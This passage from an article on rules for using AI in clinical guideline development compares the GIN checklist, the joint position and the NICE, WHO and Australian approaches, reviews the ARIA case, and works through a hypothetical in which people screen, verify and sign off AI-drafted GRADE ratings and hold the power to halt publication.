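The checklist's items on conflicts of interest go further than the joint position, which only requires authors to report their interests in a tool. Panel members should declare financial interests and intellectual property in AI, and update these declarations regularly. Anyone with a significant conflict should not help choose the tools, but can still contribute where the panel needs their expertise. Such conflicts are likely to be common, since the people who understand these tools best often help to build them. Two of the checklist's authors, Nowak and Brozek, disclose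 in the paper that they are employees and shareholders of Evidence Prime, which makes Laser AI.

Under other items, a panel that uses AI to find out what patients value should record how it did so and consider whether the tool under-represents some groups. Under-representation could change a conclusion, because a GRADE rating can depend on the smallest effect that matters to patients. A model that reflected mainly the views of healthier or wealthier patients could lead the panel to set the wrong threshold, even if every trial result was correct.

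For certainty ratings, the panel should decide who is responsible, record which GRADE domains the AI helped with and explain how people validated the AI's ratings. For recommendations, it should separate the roles of people and AI. GIN's accountability principle is that "humans should have oversight and direct the use of AI", so that they can answer for its output. Like the joint position, this principle makes people in general responsible, so each panel has to decide who does what.

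The two sets of rules also define AI differently. The joint position counts rule-based automation as AI, but GIN does not. The first version of GRADErater, which runs on decision rules, would therefore need to be declared in a Cochrane review but falls outside GIN's definition. A panel would still do well to report such tools, because a fixed rule can also produce a wrong rating.

### How GIN used a language model to write its checklist

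The working group used ChatGPT to help draft the checklist. In February 2024, the group gave the model examples from the original checklist and asked it to suggest items on AI for each of the 18 steps of guideline development. It produced 149 items. Two people reviewed them independently and agreed on changes, and then the whole group revised the list until nobody had further suggestions.

The group deleted 117 of the model's 149 suggested items. Most of these had nothing to do with using AI to develop guidelines, and some were about writing guidelines on AI in health care. The group modified 19 of the remaining 32 items and kept 13 without substantial changes. It also found important omissions and added 17 items of its own.

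These numbers come from an old model and a single prompt, so they are weak evidence of how a current model would perform. The process worked because the reviewers knew the subject well enough to see what was missing. If they had only deleted bad suggestions, the list would still have had the same gaps.

The group was less successful in testing the checklist. *Protocol for the Creation of the Guidelines International Network–McMaster Guideline Development Checklist* (Marques-Cruz, Sousa-Pinto and colleagues, 2025) describes a planned public consultation with prospective users, including WHO and NICE, England's health guidance body. For lack of time, the group instead applied the checklist to one guideline that was already largely complete. It is still unknown how long a panel would need to work through the checklist.

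### NICE, WHO and Australian guideline developers

NICE has its own position statement on AI, and a King's College London library guide quotes its aims. The statement sets out what NICE expects when anyone uses AI to generate or report evidence that its evaluation programmes consider. It should also help committee members and outside assessment groups to criticize such uses. Cochrane's rules are mainly for people who produce reviews, whereas NICE also has to judge evidence produced by others, including companies with a financial interest in the result. Its committees therefore need enough detail to challenge an AI-assisted analysis that they did not commission.

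WHO is less closely connected to the GIN rules. A staff member at its European office helped write the checklist, and the protocol names WHO as a prospective user, but neither makes it WHO policy.

In Australia, about 70 guideline developers, researchers and partners discussed AI at a 2026 workshop. NHMRC's *AI in Guidelines* reports that developers already use AI for some of their work, particularly repetitive and administrative tasks. Participants thought it should assist with structured tasks and not replace expert judgement. But many tasks combine the two. Copying a number from a table is structured work, but it can require judgement to choose the right follow-up date.

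### Where people decided in the ARIA guideline

ARIA (Allergic Rhinitis and its Impact on Asthma) is an international guideline on hay fever and related allergies. Its developers used AI to generate questions and outcomes and to help search for evidence. *Allergic Rhinitis and Its Impact on Asthma (ARIA)-EAACI Guidelines—2024–2025 Revision* (Sousa-Pinto, Bousquet and colleagues, December 2025) is the first part of the new edition and covers nasal treatments.

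Question generation is the best-documented use of AI. The developers surveyed experts, used AI tools to analyse web searches about allergic rhinitis, and asked LLMs directly for questions. *Artificial Intelligence-Supported Development of Health Guideline Questions* reports that asking LLMs directly produced 22 relevant questions, 11 of which panel members had not suggested. The panel prioritized 4 of the 22. Of the 39 questions on its final list, 6 were not among the panel's initial suggestions.

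This seems a good use of a language model, because a good suggestion can lead to a review that would otherwise never have happened, and a bad one takes up a few minutes of the panel's time. However, the study covers only one panel and cannot show whether the six extra questions improved the guideline.

Two human decisions are on public record. The panel chose which questions to pursue, and it issued the recommendations using GRADE after considering 12 criteria for each question. Marques-Cruz and colleagues do not say who checked the AI-supported search between these steps or made sure it had missed nothing important.

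### How practice compares with the rules

A member of ARIA's steering group checked the guideline against the GIN checklist. Eighteen items did not apply, mostly because the developers had not used AI for the tasks those items cover. The guideline met 14 of the other 25 items and did not meet 11. For example, its developers had not considered conflicts of interest related to AI.

ARIA was well under way before the checklist existed, so leaving out 11 of the 25 applicable items is not evidence of carelessness. But several of ARIA's authors, including Sousa-Pinto and Schünemann, also helped to write GIN's rules, so other panels will probably leave out more. An outside assessor might also have marked ARIA more strictly.

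Research on AI in living guidelines has similar gaps. Ismaila, Naqvi and colleagues (2026), in *Integrating Artificial Intelligence and Automation Into Living Guideline Development*, searched up to March 2026 and found only three studies that described a method or framework. One dates from 2009, long before LLMs. All three focused on finding, synthesizing or updating evidence. None explained who governed the use of AI or how the team controlled quality, and the two that mentioned human oversight gave few details.

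Ismaila and colleagues also used AI in their own review. GPT-4 and one person screened the records independently, and a third reviewer settled disagreements. This design is sound and resembles the joint position's example of a model as second reviewer in a rapid review. Their methods section names the model and describes the prompt in general terms, but it doesn't give the exact model version, evidence from earlier tests, or how often the model and the person agreed. The team declared no conflicts of interest, although one author co-wrote an included study that proposed a "living interactive evidence synthesis framework", and the team screened its records on a platform called Living Interactive Evidence. The joint position does not bind this paper, which appeared in another journal, but the paper shows that even a careful team can easily omit details that readers need.

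Lai and colleagues found that tests of the tools are often no better documented, which is a problem for authors who have to cite such tests to justify using a tool.

### A hypothetical update of a living guideline

Suppose a medical society maintains a living guideline on a blood-pressure drug. Its latest search finds 1,500 new records, and it wants to use an LLM to screen them, extract data and draft the GRADE ratings. The table shows one way to assign responsibility. In the table, "required" means that the joint position, RAISE or the GIN checklist covers the step. The joint position applies to authors who publish with the four organizations, and GIN's checklist is voluntary, so a society that publishes elsewhere may not have to follow either.

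| Step | Who does it in this example | Required | Left open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve the tool | Steering committee, without members who have a stake in it | Justification in advance; management of conflicts | Who approves it; how accurate it must be |
| Check excluded studies | A reviewer who screens all 1,500 records independently | Validation within the review, or verification | Size of the test; acceptable number of missed studies |
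| Verify data | Two people, for every number behind a critical outcome | Validation or verification; a description of the human check | Which items to check, and how many people |
| Sign the GRADE rating | Two methodologists without conflicts | A decision on who is responsible; a record of AI-assisted domains | Whether they rate the evidence before seeing the AI's draft |
| Approve the recommendation | The panel | Separate roles for people and AI; human accountability | What the panel must read before voting |
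| Halt publication | A methods editor who did not choose the tool | No specific rule | Whether anyone has this power |

Screening all 1,500 records by hand takes one person about 22 hours, at 0.9 minutes per abstract. The tool still saves work because the model replaces the second reviewer. The society could save most of those 22 hours by checking only a random tenth of the records that the model excluded. But if the model had wrongly excluded one large trial, this check would have only a 10% chance of finding it. RAISE would allow either approach if the team had validated the tool beforehand.

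The methodologists should rate the evidence before they see the model's draft, because people tend to accept a machine's suggestion. None of the rules require this, so a panel could record the AI's role in each GRADE domain, as GIN recommends, and still approve every draft without much thought.

The most serious gap in the GIN checklist is the power to halt publication. It has items on settling disagreements about AI output and on when to stop using a tool, but neither covers who can hold back a recommendation. Suppose that, two days before an update is due, a reviewer notices that the developer changed the underlying model halfway through extraction. A recheck finds two wrong numbers in the largest trial. The panel's chair has already announced the date and thinks the errors are too small to matter, but nobody has rerun the meta-analysis. In this example, the methods editor can delay the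 update until the team has rerun the analysis and the methodologists have signed the rating again. The society should put this power in writing before it is needed, because an editor who needs the chair's permission cannot stop publication if the chair objects.

### Vague rules or fixed thresholds

The rule against compromising rigour can be criticised for setting no numerical threshold. One team could accept a screener that finds 90% of eligible studies, another could insist on 98%, and both could claim to comply. Authors who want to use a tool also judge whether they have justified it. Flemyng acknowledges that there is no agreement on how well a tool must perform or how confident a team should be in the result.

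The usual objection to fixed thresholds is that they would soon be out of date. On the insomnia trials, for example, o3 extracted numbers much more accurately than GPT-4o with the same prompts. A minimum that was ambitious for GPT-4o could be far too low for later models, and teams might stop looking for improvements once they had passed it. Marques-Cruz and colleagues didn't name particular tools or models in their checklist so that it would stay useful as AI changes.

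Some thresholds would be unreasonable even today. In Flemyng's survey of 92 people, the summary figure for the accuracy they expected of AI in assessing risk of bias was 90%. Human reviewers would fall short of that if judged against published ratings, since the panel in Gandhi and colleagues' test matched those ratings for only 54% of trials. A single threshold for screening would also give every missed trial the same weight, however serious the omission.

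Flemyng's own advice is a compromise in which each team sets its thresholds before testing the tool. This prevents a team from lowering them after a poor result, but not from setting them low to begin with. Publishing the thresholds in the protocol, with reasons, would at least let readers object.

Stricter rules are easier to justify for procedures than for accuracy. They could require teams to publish the prompt, test it on records that were not used to write it, and name both the person who verified each critical number and someone who can stop publication. These requirements would not become outdated when a better model appeared. They would take teams little effort, and when an error reached a recommendation, others could find out how it happened.
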